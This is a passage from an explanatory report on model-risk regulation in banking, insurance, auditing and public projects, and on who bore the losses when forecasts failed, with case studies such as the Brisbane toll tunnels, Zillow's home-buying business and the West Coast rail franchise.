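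The guidance does not bind banks. The agencies write that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. A bank that lost a lot of money on an untested model would probably struggle to explain why it had done less than the agencies describe.

The agencies ask validators to check that a model's design is sound, including its assumptions and choice of data. For some models this means examining the theory behind them. For others, the agencies think measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A validator could therefore accept a black box largely because it performs well against a simpler model.

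This position seems looser than the previous one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a handbook for examiners that covered AI. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it instructed them to assess whether a bank's risk ratings for its models took explainability into account. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice issued the same day as SR 26-2, withdrew the handbook. The agencies also plan to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI, so more guidance may follow.

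The guidance puts more weight on testing. Validators should compare a model's output with what happened, normally starting before the bank first uses it. A bank with an urgent need can use the model earlier, but it should tell users about the gaps and might limit how they use it. When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the agencies suggest testing that judgement against outcomes too. A bank that did so would learn whether its staff's overrides help.

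The agencies also want effective challenge, which means criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to have them fixed. Suppose a junior analyst notices that a regression gives tow bars a negative cost, but the team that built it ignores her. She has the expertise and the independence but not the standing, so the bank has not had an effective challenge. Effective challenge is harder when the model is a black box.

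Models from outside suppliers are not exempt. Even if a bank never sees the supplier's code or data, the agencies expect it to learn about the model's design and development data and to keep checking its accuracy. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank could rely more on benchmarking for these models, and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input and seeing how the output changes. For example, a bank that buys house price forecasts could raise the interest rate by one point in both the supplier's model and its own regression, then ask the supplier about any large difference in the results.

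Other countries differ on how far a bank may rely on a supplier's model that it only partly understands. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to treat a model they do not fully understand as unfit for use, an instruction that would rule out most commercial language models if read literally.

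### Britain and Canada

Britain's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and covers banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Unlike the American agencies, the Authority expects a bank to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for how it manages model risk.

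The Authority also says that a bank should consider applying the same controls to a fixed rule or algorithm that is complex and has a material effect on decisions, even if it does not count as a model. The Authority does not ban black-box models, but it treats a lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex, so the bank should examine such a model more closely.

Canada's banking and insurance regulator published a new version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, the 2017 version remains in place. The new version covers insurers as well as banks, and includes AI. In the 2023 draft, the regulator expected validators to make sure the people concerned could understand the model, which is the most direct statement on explainability in the three countries.

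| | United States, SR 26-2 | Britain, SS1/23 | Canada, new E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Mainly covers | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks that use their own models to set capital | Banks and insurers under federal supervision |
| Generative AI | Outside the guidance | No exclusion | Inside the guideline |
| Explainability | One possible check on a model's design | A lack of it counts as complexity | Validators check it (2023 draft) |

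A Canadian bank that wanted to forecast loan losses with a language model would therefore have to put it through the same process as its other models, while an American competitor would have to work out its own process.

### A named manager and reasonable steps

Britain also holds individual managers to account. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine that manager, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps a person in that job could reasonably have taken.

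Suppose a bank's head of credit risk approves a black-box forecast of loan losses, and the losses turn out 30% higher. She could not be fined for the error alone. A regulator would ask whether the bank had broken a rule, and then what she did. If she had ordered an independent test, set a limit on the error and acted when the error exceeded it, she would have a good defence. If monitoring reports had shown rising errors for two quarters and she had not read them, using an interpretable model would not have protected her.

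A manager can be fined for failing to check that a supplier is ready, although fines on individuals are rare. When TSB Bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many customers lost access to their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready. A manager who buys forecasts from an outside firm is in a similar position, and the supplier's assurance that the product works is unlikely to be enough.

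The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that widespread use of AI could make many senior managers responsible at once. It doubts that a manager could avoid responsibility by pointing to whoever runs the computer systems or risk management. The head of lending would answer for the forecasts that lending relies on, even if a central data team built them.

Regulators and firms have long said that these rules are enough for AI. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (October 2023) summarises replies to a consultation, in which respondents said that existing governance and the senior managers' rules could deal with the risks, although some of the principles on model risk could be clearer. The House of Commons Treasury Committee was less satisfied. In January 2026 it asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including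 on the level of assurance that senior managers need when AI could cause harm.

The Authority responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and trials with firms. The examples cover consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces a law firm's summary. The Authority has added no rules specific to AI. The Mills Review, which it commissioned, also leaves the senior managers' regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the Authority to clarify how the regime applies to AI that acts on its own.

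David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the October paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects. His Investment Week article, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), describes a gap in senior managers' accountability. The uncertainty probably affects the choice of model, because a manager who does not know which steps count as reasonable has a motive to pick the model that needs the fewest.

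### Insurers

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' 2025 paper on AI deals with the choice of model more directly. It lets insurers fall back on simpler models, and it also describes two restrictions that an insurer could adopt from the start. The insurer could deploy only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune its traditional models.

Suppose an insurer sets its reserves for storm claims with a regression and runs boosted trees alongside it as a check. For one region, the regression forecasts claims of €40 million and the trees forecast €52 million. An actuary investigates and finds that the regression has no input for the age of the roofs. She adds it, and the new regression forecasts €49 million. The figure in the accounts still comes from a model that people can follow, and the insurer has gained some of the accuracy of the boosted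 trees. Retailers can do the reverse, forecasting with a black box and using a simple model as the check. They gain more of the accuracy, but their forecast is harder to defend.

The association also wants insurers to plan for cases unlike those the model was trained on, so that the model fails safely or a person takes over the decision. For complex systems that nobody can explain well enough, it recommends documented safeguards much like those Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose. All this is advice to national supervisors, who decide what insurers in their countries must do.

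### Audited estimates and public projects

Any company that publishes audited accounts has to defend the forecasts in them, such as warranty costs, bad debts and the future cash flows that justify the value of a business it has bought. Under International Standard on Auditing 540, the auditor can test such an estimate by looking at what happened after the year ended, checking how management made the estimate, or making a separate estimate for comparison. American standards offer the same choices.

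The auditor can use two of these ways without understanding the model. If management sets aside €35 million for warranty claims and the auditor's own evidence supports anything from €38 million to €46 million, the accounts are wrong by at least €3 million, however the company arrived at its figure. But checking management's method means examining the data, the assumptions and the calculation, which is harder with a black box. The standard also lists complexity among the factors that make an estimate more likely to be wrong, so a company with a complex model may face more questions and pay a higher audit fee.

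Governments have their own guides for estimating public spending. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judges agencies' estimates against the 12 steps in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). The steps include varying the main assumptions, measuring the risk of an overrun, comparing the figure with an independent estimate, and documenting the work well enough for an outside analyst to recreate it.

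To measure the risk of an overrun, an estimator might simulate a programme's costs 10,000 times and find that half the results are below $800 million and 80% are below $1 billion. An official who then approves $800 million has accepted an even chance of overspending, and the file will show it. Any model that produces a range of outcomes makes this possible, but the guide's main methods are also ones a person can follow. They are analogy with past programmes, adding up the costs of the parts, and regression on features such as weight. An estimator could save the code and data of a black-box model so that others can recreate its figure, but would find it harder to show an auditor why the figure is reasonable.

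The British Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015), which followed the government's mistakes in a competition to run a rail line, covers all kinds of official analysis. It gives separate roles to the person who commissions the work, the analysts who do it and the person who checks it, and calls for more checking when more is at stake. The commissioner has to understand the limits and uncertainty of the result. This fits the view that responsibility lies with people, because the official who commissioned the analysis cannot claim that only the analysts were responsible for understanding its uncertainty.

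### Forecasts with no legal duty of explanation

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest ordinary duties on systems it lists as high-risk. In finance, the list covers systems that judge a person's creditworthiness or set prices for their life or health insurance. It does not cover forecasts of sales, costs, budgets or traffic, although software that acts as a safety component of a road or electricity network could qualify. The duties for listed systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

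The law mainly protects people when someone makes a decision about them. A lender may have to tell a rejected applicant why, but a carmaker does not have to explain to anyone how it worked out the cost of a car.

| Forecast or decision | Duty to explain the model |
|---|---|
| Decision to refuse a person credit | Yes, under American and European law the applicant can get reasons |
| Bank's model for setting its own capital | Yes, to the supervisor that approves the model |
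| Loan losses or warranty costs in audited accounts | Management has to support its method and assumptions to the auditor, but can choose the type of model |
| Insurer's pricing or solvency model | Depends on the country; the 2025 international paper supports one |
| Cost estimate for a public project | Official guides ask for documentation and review |
| Retailer's sales forecast, carmaker's cost estimate, company's internal budget | None |

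The law therefore does not require companies to explain most of the forecasts in the last row, including some used to commit hundreds of millions of euros. A company's board, lenders or contracts may still require an explanation, and if a deal goes wrong, a court may want to see how the company reached a figure. But a retailer that rejects a more accurate model because "the regulator would not allow it" has probably misunderstood the law.

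### Judged on the method or on the result

Rules on model risk mostly create process accountability, in which people answer for how they made a decision. Bonuses and sales targets more often create outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on how having to justify a decision affects people's thinking. People became more careful and self-critical only if they knew in advance that they would answer to someone whose opinion they did not know. That person also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how the decision was reached.

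A good validation team comes close to meeting these conditions, but a budget meeting often does not, because everyone knows what figure the chief executive wants. People who know their audience's opinion tend to adopt it, and people who learn only after making a decision that they must explain it tend to defend it.

Judging people on their method rather than their results can improve their predictions, but only for some tasks. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people make predictions from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, but not when the effect of one clue depended on another. Having to justify themselves seems to have encouraged people to work out what each clue was worth, which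 doesn't help when a promotion and a holiday together raise sales by more than the sum of their separate effects. The experiments concerned people's own judgements, but a manager who expects to justify a model line by line may prefer an additive one for the same reason.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. People held accountable for their results forecast more accurately than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for their method were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of each benefit.

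Feedback could explain how these results fit together. The tournament gave people many questions and showed them the answers, so a good record was evidence of skill. A single result is much weaker evidence. In the earlier tunnel example, the better of two models comes closer to the truth on a given forecast only about 61% of the time. If bosses judged an executive's choice by that one result, an executive who chose the better model would look wrong about 39% of the time. It therefore makes sense to judge a retailer's weekly forecasts mainly on results, and a tunnel forecast mainly on how people made it.

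### The model that is easiest to defend

Managers sometimes make defensive decisions, choosing an option that offers them more protection from blame over one they think is better for their organisation. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019) asked 950 managers in one public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one defensive decision, and on average about a quarter of the decisions were defensive. The share may differ in companies, and because the managers reported on themselves, they may have admitted to fewer defensive decisions than they made.

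Choosing a forecasting model is an easy opportunity for this. Suppose a manager must choose between a regression and a black-box model for a major investment, with the following chances.

| | Regression | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 15% | 10% |
| Chance that the manager loses the job after a serious error | 10% | 50% |
| Overall chance of losing the job this way | 1.5% | 5% |

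The black-box model is better for the firm, but choosing it more than triples the manager's risk of losing the job. The manager would be equally safe with either model only if the black box's chance of a serious error fell to 3%. Nobody has measured these chances, but the difference in blame is plausible, because "we used the standard method" is a familiar excuse and a better one than "the computer said so". If senior management instead held both choices to the same tests, and the chance of losing the job after a serious error was 20% either way, the manager's overall risk would be 3% with the regression and 2% with the black box, so the manager's interest would match the firm's.

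The same reasoning can favour black boxes, because how defensible a method is depends on whether the people who assign blame already accept it. In a company whose chief executive has announced that it will use AI everywhere, a manager may find a neural network from a well-known supplier easier to defend than a moving average.

### What finance professionals describe

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, studied how people in finance weigh explainability against other demands. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 people, mostly at European banks, consultancies and AI suppliers. Each ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained the order. The researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion and did not analyze them statistically.

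They concluded that a system usually had to be accurate and compliant before anyone considered using it, and that ease of understanding then affected whether people adopted it. One interviewee, who certifies AI systems at a supplier, said that without explainability a firm "would just not get the approval". Another said explanations were mostly for the regulator.

Two project managers at the same bank said that European banking authorities do not allow black boxes, such as neural networks or complex boosting, in decision-making. The authorities' actual position seems less strict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital requirement for credit risk, and that some authorities now recognise such uses. The managers' belief has some basis, because European rules on these models require results to be plausible and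 intuitive. Dutch regulators have pointed out that an AI model's estimate may fail this test and later prove better than the traditional one.

One of these two managers also called accuracy a "solved problem", because the models his bank is allowed to use are so stable and predictable. This may be the clearest sign in the interviews that rules steer the choice of method. A bank that considers only models it expects to be approved has little reason to find out what a better one would save. Evite and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which organisations worried that a complex model would set off a long approval process. That worry can put them off before any supervisor objects.

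An interviewee who worked on a project in Asia, where supervision was lighter, said his bank used a black-box model and unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to its app, to choose whom to approve in advance for credit cards. He said the number of cardholders grew by 40% while risk stayed within the bank's limits. No outsider checked these figures, and the study does not compare the model with a simpler one on the same data, so the growth may have come more from the data than from the black box.

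Regulators were one reason for preferring familiar methods, and business teams' understanding was another. The same interviewee showed charts of Shapley values to a business team, who did not understand them because they were used to regression coefficients. He then described each input's effect in words, as linear, inverse or complex. Another interviewee used language models to put results into words, and a third warned that people must keep checking the output by hand.

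The interviews show what people in finance think the rules demand, but most did not concern the kind of forecast a board uses for a budget. Several involved tools that search documents or answer customers. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and they acknowledge that people's accounts may leave out abandoned projects and unreported compliance problems. Those cases would show how many good models the rules have kept out.

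### Useful tests and safe choices

Rules on model risk make firms run tests they might otherwise skip. One bank manager in the interviews described checking model errors every quarter and looking for dips in the input data that could spoil the results. Independent challenge is a good way to find a weak baseline or a coefficient with the wrong sign. Neither practice requires a regulator, and a retailer could copy both from the American guidance at little cost.

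The same rules can do harm when they require tests of complex models but not of simple ones. American guidance leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic, yet a simple formula can forecast badly, as Field Nation's did for individual customers. If a bank used a similar formula to forecast how much each borrower would draw on a credit line, it would not have to test the formula under SR 26-2, but it would have to fully validate a more accurate set of boosted trees. That would give a manager with little time a reason to choose the formula. Britain's approach reduces this problem by having banks consider similar controls for important calculations that are not models.

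Evite and colleagues suggest that regulators could require firms to document how they balanced accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding, and to justify the balance before they use the model. This would discourage defensive choices only if the record included the model that the firm turned down. At the German carmaker, the team might record that it chose regression over boosted trees, although regression's error was about €600 a car larger, because the controllers needed to explain the estimate to other departments. That may be a good reason, and a senior manager who reads the note can decide whether it is worth €600 a car. Whoever proposes the black box has to produce the same comparison. The exemption that the Financial Stability Institute's researchers propose for clearly better models would depend on records like this, because a firm has to measure a model's advantage to demonstrate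 it.

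## Who paid when forecasts failed

When a forecast fails, a written record of why the firm chose its model also becomes evidence about who should pay. Most disputes over failed forecasts settle before a judge decides whether the forecaster did anything wrong, so we know about them mainly from court filings, company statements and the press.

### Brisbane's Airport Link

Arup, a British design firm, forecast the traffic for Airport Link, a toll tunnel in Brisbane. Lenders and shareholders financed the tunnel, expecting tolls to repay them. According to the construction magazine ENR, traffic reached only a quarter of Arup's forecast. The tunnel's owner still owed the same debt and failed in 2013, about a year after the tunnel opened.

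The receivers, PPB Advisory, sued Arup's Australian business in 2014 for an estimated $1.7 billion (apparently US dollars, since ENR marks Australian sums separately). The trial began in October 2017, and Arup's defence collapsed within weeks. Veitch Lister Consulting, hired by the receivers, reported that the forecast contained "methodological errors and unreasonable assumptions" and fell below the standard of a reasonably competent forecaster. The Australian Financial Review reported that Arup's lead forecaster, under cross-examination, accepted a lawyer's description of some of the modelling as "totally and utterly absurd".

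Arup settled and has not disclosed the amount. Press reports estimate at least $80 million, which would be about 5% of the claim, so the lenders and shareholders probably bore most of the loss. The receivers reportedly settled because they thought winning in court would bankrupt Arup and leave them with less. Arup's Australian revenue was about $245 million a year, a seventh of the claim.

Having a model that people could understand does not seem to have protected the investors, but it helped the receivers afterwards. Another forecaster can check a traffic model's assumptions one at a time, such as how many trips people will make and how much they will pay to save ten minutes. Raymond Tillman, a traffic consultant, told ENR that a cleverer analyst could have chosen an approach that let him claim that only his judgement was wrong. A forecaster who worries mainly about being sued therefore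 has a reason to keep the method vague. With a black-box model, the receivers' expert would have had to challenge the training data, the tests and the decision to use such a model for a new tunnel.

### The Clem7 tunnel

AECOM, an American engineering firm, forecast traffic for Clem7, another Brisbane toll tunnel. The tunnel's owner, RiverCity Motorway, raised money from banks and the public, then went into receivership when toll revenue fell short.

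Creditors and small investors sued separately. AECOM settled with the creditors in 2015, for A$201 million according to ENR. Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015) gives $197 million without naming the currency, so one of them may have mislabelled US dollars. More than 1,000 investors brought the other case, a class action. TransportXtra's *AECOM offers settlement to investors in Oz toll road flop* (2016) reports that AECOM and RiverCity Motorway together agreed to settle it for $121 million, presumably in Australian dollars. Neither company admitted liability, and the settlement still needed the Federal Court's approval.

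No court ruled on how AECOM had made its forecast. The trade journal Public Works Financing attributed the creditors' settlement to improper disclosure to investors. If that is right, the dispute was at least partly about what investors were told. An interpretable model would then have helped them only if the documents they read had included its assumptions.

These cases also changed who is willing to sell traffic forecasts. AECOM has largely left the business, and the engineering firm WSP says its American arm does not make such forecasts for outside investors. One design-firm executive asked ENR whether the risk was becoming uninsurable.

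### Negligence, reliance and disclaimers

To win a negligence claim, people who lost money generally have to show that the forecaster owed them a duty of care, fell short of the standard of a reasonably competent forecaster, and caused their loss. A wrong forecast does not prove negligence by itself, because even a perfectly calibrated 95% interval misses one time in twenty.

Courts limit who is owed a duty of care. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who relied on the audited accounts to buy its shares. If a consultant writes a traffic report for a particular bank, knowing that the bank will rely on it to make a loan, the bank can sue much more easily than a stranger who finds the report online.

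Forecasters also use disclaimers. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's statement that one of the agency's clients was financially sound. The judges accepted that a bank could be liable for financial losses caused by a careless statement, but this bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". English law has since allowed courts to strike out some disclaimers as unreasonable.

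Reliance means that the forecast affected what the investors did. Suppose a bank lends money for a new tunnel after a consultant forecasts 100,000 cars a day. A competent consultant would have forecast 60,000, and 25,000 turn up. If the bank would have lent at 60,000 anyway, the consultant's mistake did not cause the loan. If it would have refused, it has a good claim, but not necessarily for everything it lost.

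In a 1996 ruling on property valuers, Britain's highest court limited damages to the part of the loss caused by the valuation error. For example, a valuer says a building is worth £10 million when it is worth £7 million, and a bank lends £9 million on it. The market then crashes, the building sells for £4 million and the bank loses £5 million. The valuer owes at most £3 million, the size of the original error, and the bank bears the rest because it took the risk that the market would fall. Courts in other countries, including Australia, have not all followed this rule.

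Australian law gives investors another way to sue over a failed forecast, because it treats a statement about the future as misleading if whoever made it had no reasonable grounds for it. A forecaster can have reasonable grounds without an interpretable model. A retailer's software supplier, for example, could point to thousands of tests on past sales. A consultant forecasting traffic for a new tunnel has few comparable roads to test on, so the consultant must rely mostly on assumptions and be able to defend them.

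### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. Zillow Group (2021) said on its November earnings call that the business depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. The forecasts influenced how much the company offered each seller, and it aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, according to the court record it submitted to the US Supreme Court (Zillow Group, 2026). On a $400,000 house, the 5.76% gain from the second quarter of 2021 would have been about $23,000. By November, Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter, or $20,000 to $28,000 a house.

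In its results that day, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and said it expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses. It also said it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The business lost about $880 million before tax that year, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022). Profits in the rest of the company kept Zillow Group's net loss for the year to $528 million. Shareholders bore most of the loss, and about 2,000 employees lost their jobs.

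Zillow's losses may have had other causes besides its forecast. In their complaint, shareholders allege that Zillow was behind its competitors and started a programme called Project Ketchup, in which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. A 7% increase on a $400,000 house is $28,000, and The Real Deal puts the average loss at about $25,000 a house before interest, so increases near the maximum could account for the whole average loss. The shareholders also allege that Zillow cut what it paid renovation contractors, many of whom then turned down work, so the company held houses for longer while the market slowed. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud.

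Zillow valued homes with a neural network, but a regression would probably have had the same trouble with a housing market that the company's chief executive called unprecedented. A record of managers' changes to the model's prices would have been more useful than a regression. For example, if the model values a house at $400,000, a manager raises the offer to $428,000, and the house sells for $403,000, the company loses $25,000. It would have made $3,000 at the model's price, so the manager's change cost $28,000. Without separate figures for the model's error and the manager's change, executives cannot tell whether to fix the model or stop managers from changing its prices.

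### What shareholders had to prove

Zillow's shares fell 32% in two days after the news came out. Shareholders sued, claiming that Zillow had misled them about why it was buying so many houses, not that it had a duty to forecast prices correctly. In August 2021 it had credited better pricing models and strong demand, without mentioning the managers' increases.

Shareholders who sue for securities fraud in the United States must show that a false or misleading statement about something important was made knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Because thousands of shareholders can hardly each prove that they read a particular statement, courts have presumed since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, and that anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly. The company can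 rebut this presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

Zillow argued that its later announcements did not correct the earlier ones, partly because it first disclosed the managers' increases after the period covered by the lawsuit. According to Real Estate News (2026), the dispute is over whether the optimistic statements were misleading in light of the closure and how much they affected the share price. In September 2025 an appeals court sided with the shareholders. Zillow had reported progress in strengthening its pricing models, then said a few months later that it had been "unable to accurately forecast future home prices", and the court found the two statements close enough that the second could count as a correction of the first. The ruling let the shareholders sue as a group but did not decide whether Zillow had committed fraud.

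The Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026. On 28 October the company agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, Reuters). If the judge approves the settlement, people who bought shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 will share what is left after their lawyers' fees. Insurers will cover about $48 million and Zillow will pay the other $164.5 million, so its current shareholders will in effect pay most of the compensation to its former ones.

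A separate rule protects company forecasts. Under a 1995 law, American companies are generally not liable to shareholders for a forward-looking statement if they label it as one and add meaningful warnings, or if the shareholders cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Companies usually mark these statements with words such as "expect", "plan" or "predict". In its annual report for 2021, for example, Zillow Group warned that its home-buying business relied on its "ability to accurately value homes". The law does not protect statements about the present or the past, which can include a company's description of its forecasting model to investors.

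| What a company might say | Protected as forward-looking? |
|---|---|
| "We expect to buy 5,000 homes a month." | Yes, with meaningful warnings |
| "We expect to make 2% on each home." | Yes, with meaningful warnings |
| "Our new pricing model is more accurate than the old one." | No, this is a claim about the present |
| "We bought more homes because our pricing improved." | No, this is a claim about the past |

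A company that can't explain its model may take a bigger legal risk by praising it than by publishing its forecasts. Executives who praise the model should have a test result to support their claims.

### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012, Britain's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to replace Virgin Trains on the West Coast main line. The bidders had forecast passenger revenue many years ahead. The department used its own GDP Resilience Model to decide how much each bidder's parent company should promise to lend the franchise if a weak economy left it short of money. This amount affected which bid looked best.

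The model's results were too low. ICAEW's *Lessons for the private sector*, a presentation from the accountants' professional body, quotes the official findings. Officials had used inconsistent elasticities, which measure how strongly passenger revenue responds to the economy. They had also given bidders information too confusing to show how large a loan they would need. Checks on the model were inadequate given its importance. The department also admitted mistakes in how it had allowed for inflation.

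An inconsistent elasticity can change the loan a great deal. If the economy ends up 2% smaller than expected, revenue falls by 3% with an elasticity of 1.5 and by 2% with an elasticity of 1. On revenue of £1 billion a year, the parent company would need to cover a shortfall of £30 million in the first case and £20 million in the second.

Virgin challenged the decision in court, and the department cancelled the competition in October. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million at least, including refunds of what the bidders had spent. FirstGroup also lost a contract it thought it had won.

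People could understand this model's errors. Someone who compared the elasticities, or asked whether the figures included inflation, could have found them before the department announced the winner, but nobody with enough authority made sure that these checks were done.

*Analytical modelling and UK Government policy* (Oldfield and Haig, 2021) describes two official responses. The Laidlaw report of 2012 examined what went wrong in the competition. Nicholas Macpherson, the head civil servant at the Treasury, then reviewed models across government. In his final report, HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance* (2013), he recommended that each important model should have a single senior owner, responsible for it throughout its life, and that departments should decide from the start how they would check it. The owner does not have to build the model but has to confirm that it is fit for purpose,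 much like the named managers at British banks.

In the West Coast case, a named owner could have asked who had checked the elasticities and refused to let the department use the loan figures until somebody had. This would work equally well for a black-box model if the owner could get useful evidence about it. The owner also needs the time and standing to delay a decision that ministers want. In 2022 the National Audit Office was still examining how far departments had adopted Macpherson's principles.

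### When the forecast comes from software

A company that buys forecasting software usually has a weaker claim than those over Arup's and AECOM's forecasts for particular tunnels, because the contract limits what the supplier has to pay. Such contracts often cap damages at a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If a retailer pays $300,000 a year for a forecasting service and one bad forecast leaves it with $12 million of unsold stock, this cap limits its claim to 2.5% of the loss.

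Courts do not always enforce these caps. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), an English council sued the computer company ICL over software for administering a local tax. An error in the software overstated the population, so the council set the tax too low. The contract limited ICL's liability to £100,000. The trial judge found the limit unreasonable, partly because ICL was much larger than the council and had £50 million of insurance, and awarded the council £1.3 million. The Court of Appeal agreed that the limit was unreasonable but cut the damages to about £685,000, because the council had recovered the rest from taxpayers the following year.

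American courts are generally more willing to enforce a cap between two businesses, except for fraud and, in many states, gross negligence. They also often stop a buyer from suing in negligence over a financial loss that the contract already covers. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But the rules compensate individuals for injury and damage to personal property or data, so they would not cover the retailer's unsold stock.

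Even without a cap, the retailer would have to show that the software was at fault. The supplier could blame the retailer's own data, a buyer who raised the forecast, or a change in the market that no model could have predicted. An interpretable model makes it easier to settle the dispute. With a black box, the retailer depends on the stored records of each forecast, so its contract should give it access to them. A retailer that cannot negotiate a higher cap should probably treat the supplier's forecast as if its own staff had made it, since it will bear nearly all of the loss.

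### Ohio's data centres

A contract can also settle who pays before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. A company planning a data centre tells the local electricity utility how much power it will need, and the utility may build power lines to meet that forecast. If the data centre then uses much less power, the utility still has to recover the cost of the lines, and under ordinary rates much of it would fall on other customers.

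On 9 July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved special terms for data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio, in case 24-508-EL-ATA. According to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*, an analysis of the order, the terms apply to new data centres and expansions of more than 25 megawatts, and to mobile data centres of more than 1 megawatt.

- The customer pays each month for at least 85% of the capacity in its contract, depending on its size, even if it uses less. The minimum was 65% before.
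- It has up to four years to build up to its full capacity, during which the minimum rises.
- The contract then runs for at least eight more years, so the commitment can last 12 years.
- Customers without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves have to put up more collateral.

A customer can leave early only after an initial period, and must pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges. In AEP Ohio's proposal, that period ended five years after the build-up, Power Magazine reported. A customer that had asked for too much capacity could also transfer up to 25% of it to another data centre.

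A company that contracts for 200 megawatts but needs only 120 would pay for 130 under the old minimum and 170 under the new one. At an illustrative charge of $10 a month per kilowatt, the overestimate would cost the company $500,000 a month instead of $100,000, and the exit fee would be $61.2 million.

AEP Ohio does not need to understand the model the company used to forecast its demand, whether a spreadsheet or a neural network, because the company bears most of the cost of asking for too much power. The terms also discourage developers from requesting power for projects they may never build. They do less to protect other customers after the contract ends, because power lines usually last for decades and the 12 years may run out long before the utility has recovered their cost.

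AEP argues that the requirements keep other customers from paying for the data centres' share of the grid. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disagrees in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). Its expert witness testified that the terms could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", and the association complains that neither the utility nor the commission produced an analysis to support their claims. It also points out that AEP told investors the minimum payments were helping to raise its revenue.

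The manufacturers' objection would be strongest if the minimum payments exceeded the cost of the new lines. The settlement behind the order partly addresses this. Power Magazine reported that AEP Ohio would record any exit fees and seized collateral as money owed to customers, with interest, and ask the commission to approve how to return it. This does not cover the ordinary monthly minimum payments, so other customers still depend on the commission to check whether AEP Ohio is collecting more than the lines cost.
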